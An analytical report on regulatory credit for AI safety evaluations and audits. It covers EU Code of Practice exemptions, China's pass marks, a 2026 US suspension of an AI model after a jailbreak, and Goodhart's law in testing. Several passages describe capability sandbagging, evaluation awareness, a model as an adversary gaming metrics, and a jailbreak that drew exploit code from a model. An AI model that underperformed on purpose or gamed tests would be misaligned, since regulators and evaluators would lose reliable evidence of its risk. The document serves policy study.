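# Regulatory credit for AI safety evaluations and the gap between measured and actual risk

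## What regulatory credit is and what it rests on

When a developer of the most advanced AI models signs the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), it agrees to let independent outside evaluators test each new model for serious risks. The developer may first use a set of quick benchmarks (standard tests that yield a score) to compare the new model with another whose risks it already treats as acceptable. The developer does not have to bring in outside evaluators if the new model scores no higher and the developer neither foresees a new way for it to cause harm nor knows of any other reason to think it riskier.

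That exemption is an example of regulatory credit, which is any legal advantage a developer gains from the result of a safety evaluation or an audit. A safety evaluation tests what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. An audit is an outside check of a developer's practices and claims, and may include testing the model. The public's interest is in actual safety, but a developer can gain the advantage from a good result even when its model is less safe than the result suggests.

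The European code is voluntary and offers developers one way to meet duties under the EU's AI Act. Those duties fall on the companies that build the most capable models. The chairs of the code's drafting groups assumed that there would be only about 5 to 15 such companies, in a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*.

### What the developer gains

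The largest advantage is permission to release. A regulator, or the law itself, keeps a model off the market until its results meet some standard. A softer version leaves the decision with the developer. Under the European Commission's Code, signatories decide before release whether a model's "systemic" risks (large-scale harms such as help with biological weapons, or loss of human control) are acceptable, and they report to the Commission's AI Office.

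A good result can also reduce a developer's duties without deciding whether the model may go on sale. If a model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer", its developer does not need an outside evaluation or published summaries of the model's safety documents, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. A talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, *The EU Code of Practice*, illustrates the sensible reason for this with a hypothetical case in which a company trains three models of different sizes together, Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. Once the company has shown that Opus is safe and has put similar protections on Sonnet, a second full assessment would mostly repeat the first.

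Legal protection matters later, usually when something has gone wrong and someone sues. A safe harbour is a rule that protects a developer from liability or penalty if it has met stated conditions, which can include passing an evaluation or having a clean audit. The European Code gives less protection than this, since its text says that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. "Safe harbour" can also mean protection for the people who look for problems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends this kind for good-faith safety research and auditing, on condition that auditors follow established best practice, and warns against creating a gap in liability.

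The smallest advantage is a lower penalty. The developer is still found at fault but pays a smaller fine because it had run tests or submitted to an audit.

Permission and lighter duties usually come before anyone has seen the model in wide use, so they depend almost entirely on the test. A court or an enforcement agency acts after harm has occurred and can weigh the earlier test result against what happened, unless the statute makes passing the test decisive.

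### The evidence that earns credit

Capability tests measure what a model can do when testers try to get the most out of it. This effort, called elicitation, includes better prompts, extra tools, more computing time and further training, and is meant to keep a test from understating what the model can do. The European Commission's Code lists fourteen capabilities that may be sources of systemic risk, including offensive hacking, help with chemical or biological weapons, and deception. Under the Code, developers' elicitation should match the effort that a relevant misuser could make and the tools that the model is likely to have in use. A high score shows that the model has the capability, but a low score may mean either a weak model or weak elicitation, and the European exemption gives credit for low scores.

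Capability tests don't measure how inclined a system is to do a task. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a system's ability to complete a task reveals little about when it will attempt the task, how often it will succeed, or whether the setting allows harm to result. For the same reason, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study in a collection from the EU's Joint Research Centre, proposes that regulators use safety benchmarks alongside capability triggers.

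Behaviour tests address inclination directly by measuring how a model tends to act, including whether it deceives, ignores the law, or resists changes to its goals. But testers see conduct only under test conditions. The European Commission's Code therefore asks for "external validity", meaning that results should be good enough to serve as a proxy for behaviour outside the test, and suggests that developers document how the test environment differs from the real one. External validity is much harder to achieve when a model has evaluation awareness, the ability to tell that it is being tested, because the test itself then influences how the model behaves.

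Safeguard tests measure how well the barriers around a model hold. Testers attack them with jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a refusal) or with further training that removes the refusals. The result covers only the attacks the testers thought of and the number of attempts they made. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) illustrate the effect of repeated attempts with hypothetical attackers who succeed 1, 3 or 5 per cent of the time on each independent try. At 1 per cent, the chance of at least one success in a hundred tries is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63 per cent; at 5 per cent, success is almost certain. A safeguard that stops 99 attacks in 100 may therefore do little against an attacker who keeps trying, although real attempts are rarely independent, so the chance of success may rise quite differently for an actual model.

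Audits of practice examine the company as well as the model. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as verifying a developer's safety and security claims and assessing its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information. They want this wider scope because risk arises from digital systems, computing hardware and governance together, so a rigorous test of one component can support a wrong conclusion about the whole. A model can also do harm inside the company without ever reaching a customer.

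How much an audit leaves out depends on its depth. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company at the lower levels, and can rule out material deception by the company only at the top level. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that the upper two levels were not yet feasible. An accurate conclusion can also become misleading within days or weeks if the model, the software around it or users' habits change.

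### Measured risk, actual risk and two kinds of error

Measured risk is the level of risk that the evaluation results indicate. Actual risk is the probability and severity of harm when people use the model, and nobody observes it directly in advance. Measured risk can be higher or lower than actual risk. Test questions leaked into the training data inflate a capability score, while a test without the tools available in real use may lower it. Actual risk can also rise without any change to the model. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* gives the example of a safeguard that nobody has tested with the permissions and components of the real deployment.

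Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, supply a notation that fits the problem. Let $G(s)$ be the regulator's true goal, here the actual safety of a model $s$, and let $M(s)$ be a metric that the regulator can see, here a safety score on which higher is better. Since the regulator cannot see $G$, it sets a threshold $c$ and allows every model with $M(s) \geq c$. Now add a level $g$ of actual safety that the regulator would accept if it could see it. A false pass is an unsafe model that meets the test's passing standard:

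$$M(s) \geq c \quad \text{but} \quad G(s) < g.$$

A false fail is a model that is safe enough and misses the standard: $M(s) < c$ but $G(s) \geq g$.

For any given test, a higher threshold means fewer false passes and more false fails, so choosing $c$ partly determines who bears the errors. A false pass exposes the public to risk, while a false fail delays the developer or forces another round of testing, and keeps a harmless product from users. The European Commission's Code leans towards caution by requiring a developer that claims the exemption to include a wide safety margin for measurement error and uncertainty about the comparison model. This margin raises the threshold but doesn't make the test more accurate, which is the only way to reduce both kinds of error.

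Regulators accept indicators despite this mostly because the alternatives are worse. The gravest harms are rare, so a dangerous model can run for a long time without an incident. Other harms take time to appear, or need real users and real attackers. For instance, an AI agent's reliance on outdated information may show up only in real use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites a count by the security company CrowdStrike of more than ninety organisations where attackers inserted malicious prompts into working AI tools during 2025. Tests before release could not have recorded these attacks.

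Actual risk remains hard to measure after release because many organisations don't monitor the AI systems they run. *The Watchtower Imperative* reports that fewer than half actively monitor them for accuracy, drift and misuse, and that only 9 per cent of small firms do. Some harms are also irreversible, so a regulator that waited for proof of actual risk would get it too late to prevent them. An indicator is at least available before release, and a developer can know in advance what it has to show.

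### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, writing on British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, came later from Keith Hoskin and Marilyn Strathern. A related principle, Campbell's law, is even closer to regulation. It holds that the more a society uses an indicator to make decisions, the more people will try to corrupt it. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms that these sayings combine. The safety-testing examples below illustrate the mechanisms and are not claims about any particular developer.

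In the **regressional** variant of Goodhart's law, selecting on an imperfect score also selects for luck. Suppose a developer trains twenty nearly identical versions of a model and presents the one that gave the fewest harmful answers. Part of that version's lead is real, and part comes from the questions that happened to be on the test. The score is $M = G + \xi$, where $G$ is actual safety and $\xi$ is the error. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) derives how much of a high score reflects the goal when both terms follow a bell curve. If safety and error are independent, and safety has four times the variance of the error across models, the formula gives four-fifths, so a fifth of the average lead among models that clear a high bar is luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of goal-directed systems, treats this variant as the easiest to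 correct for, because someone who knows the size of the error can discount the score. The discount corrects the average but cannot identify which models were lucky.

In the **extremal** case, pressure pushes the score into a range where its old relation to the goal no longer holds. For example, refusal rates on a standard set of harmful requests might track real misuse fairly well among models that refuse 50% to 90% of the set. If developers then train their models until they refuse every item, the remaining danger lies in requests outside the set, such as a harmful project broken into innocent-looking steps, and a perfect score carries almost no information about those. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to an instrument that misreads wind speeds above its design limit.

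In the **causal** case, someone raises the score by changing something that does not affect the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of training against a learned score, gives answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a scoring system may learn to reward length, and selecting on that score then yields longer answers that are no better. Something similar could happen in a safety evaluation. If careful developers' models tend to add warnings to risky answers, a grader may learn to reward warnings, and a developer could then raise its score by attaching one to every answer without removing any dangerous content.

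In the **adversarial** case, another party with its own goals acts on its knowledge of the metric. For example, a developer might train a model on questions that resemble the regulator's test. This is gaming, meaning effort that improves the measured result without reducing actual risk, and regulatory credit can itself be the motive. Manheim and Garrabrant call the incentive-driven form the cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed them. In their model, the regulator's incentive adds the regulator's metric to the agent's existing goals, which fairly describes how credit affects a developer.

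With AI, the model itself may be the adversary. The 2022 study of learned scores ruled this out for the systems it examined because they were too weak for such strategies, but said later systems might be capable of them. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026), a taxonomy of such behaviour, lists "capability sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms and so could stay below a threshold that would trigger closer scrutiny. Its inclusion in the taxonomy does not show how often it happens.

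A forum reply to the fourfold scheme, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, questions whether the regressional variant belongs under Goodhart's law and finds "adversarial" too broad to be of much use. Both objections are partly right, since chance error arises without any pressure from a regulator, and an adversary can work through any of the other three mechanisms. The distinctions still help in designing credit because the remedies differ. For example, a larger test reduces chance error but doesn't help when a developer has seen the questions.

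Pressure on a score does not always go to waste, either. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the metric too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Which form applies depends on how often the score is wildly wrong (the tails of the error). Majka and El-Mhamdi add a benign form, in which the score gradually gets worse at ranking the top candidates but the goal keeps rising with it. Their bell-curve case is benign. In another of their examples, very large errors are fairly common and tend to occur where the goal is low, and selecting ever harder on the score drives the expected value of the goal towards zero.

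A regulator who sees only the score cannot tell these situations apart. Ulurmak and Kurban argue that a symptom, such as a model's sensitivity to the wording of a question, does not identify a mechanism, and that a claim of divergence needs a separate measure of the target. That measure could be a set of attacks held back from the developer, or a count of harms that independent judges have confirmed. It must not reuse the test's questions or graders, or the two measures will share their mistakes. If the score and the separate measure improve together, the case for the credit is strong. The evidence on each form of credit therefore has to show how much of the measured improvement is real when a regulator gives credit.

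## Approval to release on the strength of a test

To get permission to release a generative AI service in China, a company files the service with the regulator and submits a report on its safety. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from TC260, the country's cybersecurity standards committee, sets numerical pass marks for that report. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, says the document sets the standard for the security assessment in Article 17 of China's Interim Measures on generative AI.

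Providers build three banks of test questions and draw random samples from them. The largest bank covers 31 listed risks, including incitement to subvert state power, ethnic discrimination, disclosure of trade secrets and invasion of privacy. The second holds questions a model should refuse, and the third holds questions it should answer.

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Result needed |
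|---|---|---|---|
| Content covering the 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers free of every listed risk |
| Questions to refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions to answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The best feature of the design is that a model can't meet both refusal limits by refusing everything. Such a model would produce almost no harmful content, but it would break the limit on needless refusals. The questions a model must answer include some on China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a provider can't pass by having its model avoid politics.

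The 90 per cent standard is cruder. It allows 100 answers in a sample of 1,000 to contain a listed risk, and an insult about someone's home region counts the same as the promotion of terrorism. No kind of risk has its own pass mark, and a bank of 2,000 questions can include as few as 50 (2.5 per cent) on some risks. A model that gave a bad answer to every question on three such risks, and to no others, would score about 92.5 per cent on average and pass. The score can also overstate the risk to users, because TC260 applies the standard to the model's raw output and people who use a well-filtered service may see fewer bad answers.

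A provider may run the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. An in-house report needs the signatures of senior managers, including the company's legal representative. A provider that misses a requirement explains why and may argue that another measure has the same effect, and the report's conclusion is then that the service "partially" meets the requirements. TC260 does not specify how the regulator should treat such a report, or require it to accept a perfect one. Meeting the pass marks is therefore strong evidence in a filing but does not guarantee approval. One filing can also support many services, because a provider that builds on another company's model must use a model already on file with the regulator.

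Passing a test based on the list of 31 risks gives limited evidence about the gravest harms. TC260 tells providers to watch for AI that may deceive people or copy itself, and for misuse of AI to write malware or make biological and chemical weapons, but it sets no pass mark for any of these.

The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China then issued a full national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. The 90 per cent pass rate remains among its main requirements. The bank sizes, sample sizes and refusal limits are unchanged but now appear in an appendix headed "for Reference". The introduction again links the standard to filing and registration. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published English translations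 of both texts, says in a note that the stricter measures may be hard to enforce in such a competitive industry.

The national standard also suggests that developers use a bank of risky questions to improve a model and then test it again. The test procedure does not require these practice questions to differ from the ones that decide whether the model passes. A provider could therefore train a model on its own test questions, and the 90 per cent would then partly measure how well the model had learned them.

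### The suspension and return of Claude Fable 5

In the United States, a model was withdrawn from the market in June 2026 because of an unfavourable finding, and it returned after further testing. Anthropic had released two versions of one underlying model on 9 June. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity, and released Claude Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, to the general public.

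According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private outside organisations and the company's own teams had already attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. Nobody had found a "universal jailbreak", a single method that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic had also said at launch that perfect resistance was probably impossible and that people would find narrower bypasses.

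On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive requiring US approval before any foreign national could use either model. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes this as an unprecedented use of export-control law. The directive covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

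Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts that the government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon. The researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

The administration cited national security and feared that hostile users could bypass the guardrails, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Anthropic's own claims gave this fear some basis. Only the safeguards kept Fable 5's users from the abilities of Mythos 5, which the company describes as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. An official who has just learned of one bypass can't know how many others exist, and an attacker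 might find them first. David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar, said that officials issued the order "reluctantly" after Anthropic refused their request to fix or withdraw the model, the Miami Herald reported.

Anthropic replied that the finding was narrow and not unique to its model. In its own tests, many less capable models, including its older Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases by leading developers. Anthropic has a great deal at stake in the result of these comparisons, and its account changed a little. In its 12 June statement, it mentioned only minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and it first mentioned the exploit code in its 30 June post.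 The claim is still fairly easy to check, because other researchers with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison.

On 26 June the government allowed Mythos 5 to return to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove. Meanwhile, Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier for Fable 5. The classifier is a smaller AI system that monitors requests and answers and blocks those it classes as dangerous. On 30 June the company reported that it blocked the specific technique from Amazon's report in over 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic also reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, had tested both the old and the new safeguards and, in Anthropic's words, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The government lifted the controls that day, and Fable 5's users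 regained access on 1 July.

### What the 99 per cent figure measures

The figure is a block rate for one known technique, not for all attacks or even all attempts to get hacking help from Fable 5. Anthropic does not state how many attempts it counted, how much they varied or who made them. A technique that fails 99 times in 100 when testers repeat it word for word may succeed more often when an attacker rewrites it. But the classifier might also block close variants it was not trained on. To find out, testers who had not seen the classifier would have to write new variants and report the block rate on those.

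The link to actual risk is weaker still, because Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic says could find the same vulnerabilities. If Anthropic is right, other models, possibly including Opus 4.8, can still give users most of what the new classifier blocks. If the government was right to suspect a wider weakness, the 99 per cent block rate covers only the part that Amazon's researchers had already found. The classifier may have been a sensible repair in both cases, but its block rate doesn't show that the risk from Fable 5 fell by anything like 99 per cent.

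Anthropic's own proposal for rating jailbreaks would give a better idea of the danger. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, the company is drafting a scale with four criteria:

- how far the bypass takes a user beyond tools that are already available
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily someone could learn of it

A block rate is evidence mainly of how much effort an attacker needs. If Anthropic's comparisons are correct, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion, which would be an argument against the suspension rather than for the repair.

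The new classifier introduced in the June repair also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's classifiers to block many probably benign requests as a safety margin.

The public record doesn't establish that Fable 5 returned because it passed a test. The record includes the dates, the new classifier, Anthropic's account of CAISI's review and a post by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions* quotes Lutnick's post as saying that his team had "worked closely with Anthropic to analyze and approve Fable 5". He described the aims as alignment across the US government and American leadership in AI. The quoted words contain no block rate, test or passing standard.

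The timing of events suggests that the classifier's result persuaded the government. This inference is reasonable, since Anthropic built the classifier with the government's help to fix the fault that prompted the order. But in the same weeks, Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government evaluators, and computing power for joint research. Bove also points to the company's planned stock-market listing, which gave it a reason to resolve its dispute with the government. Mythos 5 came back first despite having fewer safeguards, so its partial return probably depended on who would use it.

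CAISI's verdict doesn't settle the matter either. If its researchers found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong, that can't explain why the government suspended the model with the old ones and approved it with the new. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, noted in July that some analysts had criticised the reversal as lacking transparency, according to MeriTalk.

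### Voluntary testing before release

Anthropic had by then worked with US government partners on pre-release testing for nearly two years. On 2 June, a week before Fable 5's launch, President Trump issued an executive order to broaden such cooperation, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to produce a secret benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for testing. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how high a model must score to count as a "covered frontier model".

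A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and the two sides choose together which partners get early access. The order cannot be read as creating a compulsory licence or pre-clearance. A model therefore does not need to pass a test before release, and a poor result gives the government no new power to stop the release. The government could still consider the result when making a decision under other powers, such as the export controls used on Fable 5.

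The White House finished the framework at the start of August but didn't publish the document, the test metrics or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The executive order makes the benchmark and the threshold secret but not the framework, and observers had expected to see it (Axios, 2026, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*). It was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared. But Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had reviewed a draft (cited in Campus Technology, 2026, *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*).

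Keeping the test questions secret is easy to defend. Campus Technology points out that a detailed public benchmark of hacking ability could help attackers improve their own systems. Secrecy also makes it harder for developers to train their models on the questions. Secrecy about the procedure is harder to justify, because it prevents customers, researchers and smaller developers from checking whether the government treats companies alike. A Semafor columnist compares the secret procedure unfavourably with drug approval and car safety, but suspects there is little to hide yet, since nobody knows how to certify a model as safe.

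The entry rule gives developers a reason to want a low score. Write $K(s)$ for the hacking ability that the benchmark measures in model $s$, and $k$ for the secret threshold. The framework covers the model only if

$$K(s) \geq k.$$

A developer whose model scores just below $k$ saves up to 30 days of review. It also doesn't have to share the model before release, and it chooses its first customers alone. Because the scheme is voluntary, a developer can get the same benefits by declining to take part. But after June a refusal might look risky, and a "not covered" finding would be useful to show an official who later had doubts about the model. A low score would benefit the developer much more if Congress made the review compulsory.

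Weak elicitation or deliberate underperformance can leave a dangerous model below $k$. The order also lets a developer ask about a model still under development, and it has no rule for retesting the model after more training or new tools. The NSA controls the threshold, which gives some protection because the developer can't set its own test, as it can in China. The amount of protection depends on who runs the tests and how hard they try, and the government has disclosed neither.

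Semafor notes that people familiar with the plan told Politico it would test only the top products of US developers and exempt lower-cost ones. If, as Anthropic argues in defence of Fable 5, Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could both reproduce the exploit demonstration that alarmed the government, then a model's price and origin are poor guides to whether it can do that kind of harm. The exemption makes more sense if the government cares mainly about abilities that only the strongest models have.

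CAISI's position has weakened in the meantime. In November the Associated Press reported, in a story carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The Spanish version, El Comercio's *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU*, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and two former officials said its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political influence over its findings, while others hope the connection will bring it money and attention. Either way, outsiders have less information for judging a developer's report that the centre approved of its safeguards.

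### Release unless a court stops it

In October 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a draft federal bill that would work differently. The government could stop a model's release or use only if there were a foreseeable and imminent danger of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington.

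Developers would still have to test. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically review each developer and its models and report any imminent risk of the listed kinds within 72 hours. Developers could pay these evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the outcome. The bill follows a policy framework that Anthropic published in June. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the framework covers a developer of very large models only if its annual AI revenue is above $500 million or its annual spending on AI research is above $1 billion.

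A developer would gain less from a good test result under this bill than under a rule that requires a pass, because the model could go on sale without one. A bad result would matter only if it helped prove a danger of the stated size, and the Fable 5 bypass, as Anthropic describes it, would fall far short of that. This threshold would protect developers and users from a sudden shutdown over a minor fault. A judge would also have to weigh the evidence before any suspension, whereas the June directive took effect immediately.

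The drawback is a greater chance that a dangerous model stays on the market. The word "imminent" could be a serious obstacle, because a pre-release test shows what a model can do but seldom when someone will use it to cause harm. An evaluator might find that a model gives substantial help with a biological weapon and still doubt that the harm is imminent enough to report. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House of Representatives. That bill would let the government halt dangerous deployments, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, which also notes that Anthropic is proposing rules for itself.

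A more recent House bill, the American AI Security Act, would make the voluntary review mandatory. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced it on 10 November, and a week later Gottheimer argued publicly that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the bill would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before first release and after substantial changes. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, however, the developer could release the model anyway, so a shortage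 of NSA staff could clear a model for release just as passing the test would.

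## Lighter duties and legal protection after a test or audit

Developers in the EU decide for themselves whether to release a general-purpose AI model, so a good test result mainly gives them fewer duties. The most detailed rule that does this is the exemption for "similarly safe or safer models" in the European Commission's Code of Practice.

### The EU rule on similar models

The rule applies to each risk separately. The Code names four that every signatory must assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. A new model can qualify for lighter treatment on manipulation and still need the full assessment on cyberattacks.

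The developer first needs an older model to compare with, which the Code calls a safe reference model. A model can serve as the reference for a given risk if it meets three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the Commission published this part of the Code in July 2025. Alternatively, it has gone through the full risk assessment, its developer has found the risks acceptable, and the AI Office has received the report.
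2. The developer of the new model knows enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a company's own models. Another company's model can serve too, if the developer has everything a full assessment would need, including the model's parameters (the numbers that training sets).
3. Nobody has any other reasonable ground to think that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

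The first condition is looser than it looks. A model released before July 2025 can be a reference without ever having had the full assessment, and a later one needs only a report that the AI Office has received, even if the office hasn't checked it. The exception for older models matters less every year, since few new frontier models score as low as a model from early 2025.

The new model must then count as similar, meaning that it has no new way to cause the harm, it scores no higher on "light-weight" benchmarks (within a negligible margin of error), and there is no other reason to expect more risk. Such a reason could be any known difference in design, tendencies, tools or safeguards that could foreseeably and materially raise the risk. The Code lets developers disregard small gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.

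Four duties then fall away or shrink:

| Duty | Ordinary rule | If the model qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing before release | Independent evaluators test the model | No outside test for that risk |
| Outside access after release | Evaluators get free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | No such access for that risk |
| Regular updates | The AI Office gets a new report at least every six months on the developer's most capable models | No six-monthly update, if the model qualifies on every identified risk |
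| Publication | The developer publishes a summary of its report where this helps to assess or reduce risk | No published summary |

The Code is less clear about publication than about updates, because it does not specify whether a model must qualify on every risk before its developer may skip publishing the summary.

The developer must still identify the risks, test the model itself, report serious incidents and send the AI Office a report justifying the comparison. It must also revise that report when something materially undermines its reasons for thinking the risk acceptable. But the lighter duties in the first two rows of the table remove the outsiders who might have found a mistake before or after release. The developer itself decides that its model qualifies, and the AI Office normally gets the justification by the day the model goes on sale, so people will usually already be using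 the model by the time an official disagrees.

A developer without a similar model may still skip the outside test if it searches early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and finds no qualified evaluator. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. A developer that relies on a similar model must also leave a safety margin, but in that case the outside test is considered unnecessary, while after a failed search its absence is considered a loss.

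### One assessment for a family of models

Suppose a company trains a model called Large and a cheaper one called Small. Outside evaluators test Large, the company judges its risks acceptable, and the AI Office receives the report. Small then takes the light-weight benchmarks, with these invented results:

| Benchmark | Large | Small |
|---|---|---|
| Finding software flaws | 60 | 45 |
| Planning biological laboratory work | 70 | 52 |
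| Persuasion | 55 | 55 |

Small scores no higher than Large on any test. If the company offers both models through the same service, with the same filters and tools, Small probably qualifies to inherit Large's result on every risk tested here without a separate outside test. This frees scarce evaluators to test stronger models.

Suppose the company lets anyone download Small but keeps Large on its own servers. Users could then remove Small's safeguards, but not Large's. The scores haven't changed, but Small no longer qualifies on biological weapons and cyberattacks, because the company knows of a difference that could foreseeably raise the risk. Small therefore needs its own outside evaluation. Comparing scores is the least important part of the test when two models are released in different ways.

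The rule protects less well against mistakes in the first assessment. Say that Large's evaluators missed a prompting technique that would have raised its laboratory score from 70 to 85. Small still scores below Large, so the comparison holds, but the assessment understated the danger of both models. If the company later learns this and Large loses its status as a reference, the Code gives the company six months to find another reference for Small or to complete everything it skipped. Small doesn't automatically come off the market in the meantime, but the company may have to act sooner, since signatories must restrict or withdraw a model as necessary if they no longer find its risks acceptable.

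A chain of comparisons could also go wrong. If each new model may exceed its reference by a small amount $\delta$, and each then serves as the reference for the next, the $n$th model may exceed the one that outsiders actually tested by

$$n\delta.$$

With $\delta$ at 2 points, the fifth model in the chain could be 10 points more capable. The Code does not expressly forbid such a chain, but it is better read as ruling one out. A reference model released after July 2025 must have completed the full assessment, and the Code describes a model that used the exemption as having skipped or reduced parts of it. The AI Office could settle the question with one sentence of guidance.

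The Code makes a second comparison of this sort in its rules on theft. Signatories must protect their models against hackers and dishonest insiders, but a model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. Thieves have little reason to steal a model worse than one they can get for free. The exemption depends on ranking the two models correctly, so a test that understates the new model's capabilities could leave a valuable model with less protection than it needs.

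### Other routes in the AI Act

The AI Act itself offers a larger reduction in duties than the Code does. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model is powerful enough to carry systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Under Article 52, the developer may argue when it notifies the Commission that its model exceptionally does not present systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. Poor benchmark results are an obvious argument. If the Commission accepts, the developer is exempt from all the extra duties for systemic-risk models, including the duty to evaluate the model. Unlike the similar-model rule, this exemption depends on the Commission, which can reject arguments it finds insufficient. If the Commission has designated a model as carrying systemic risk, the developer can ask for reassessment after six months,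 with new and detailed reasons.

The Act normally treats AI products for sensitive uses such as hiring, education and lending as high-risk, but Article 6(3) exempts a product that poses no significant risk because it does only a minor job. The job might be a narrow procedural task, polishing work a person has already finished, spotting departures from earlier decisions, or preparing material for someone else to assess. A tool that profiles people never qualifies. Providers judge for themselves whether a product is exempt, record their reasons before sale and show them to the authorities on request. This credit depends on a description of the product's task rather than a test score, so the danger is that a buyer may let a "preparatory" tool make the decision in practice.

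Technical standards give firmer protection. Under Article 40, a product or model that conforms to a harmonised European standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, once the EU has published the standard's reference in its Official Journal. An authority that disagrees must show why. The presumption does not cover risks that the standard omits. Signing the Code of Practice does not bring this presumption.

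The Code can still reduce a developer's fine. Article 101 allows the Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. When it sets the amount, the Commission must take into account the commitments a provider made under a code of practice. The Act doesn't guarantee a reduction or give a formula for one. A developer could also make commitments and then break them, so the Commission would have to look at what the developer actually did if it wanted the reduction to reflect safety.

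### Capability thresholds in company frameworks

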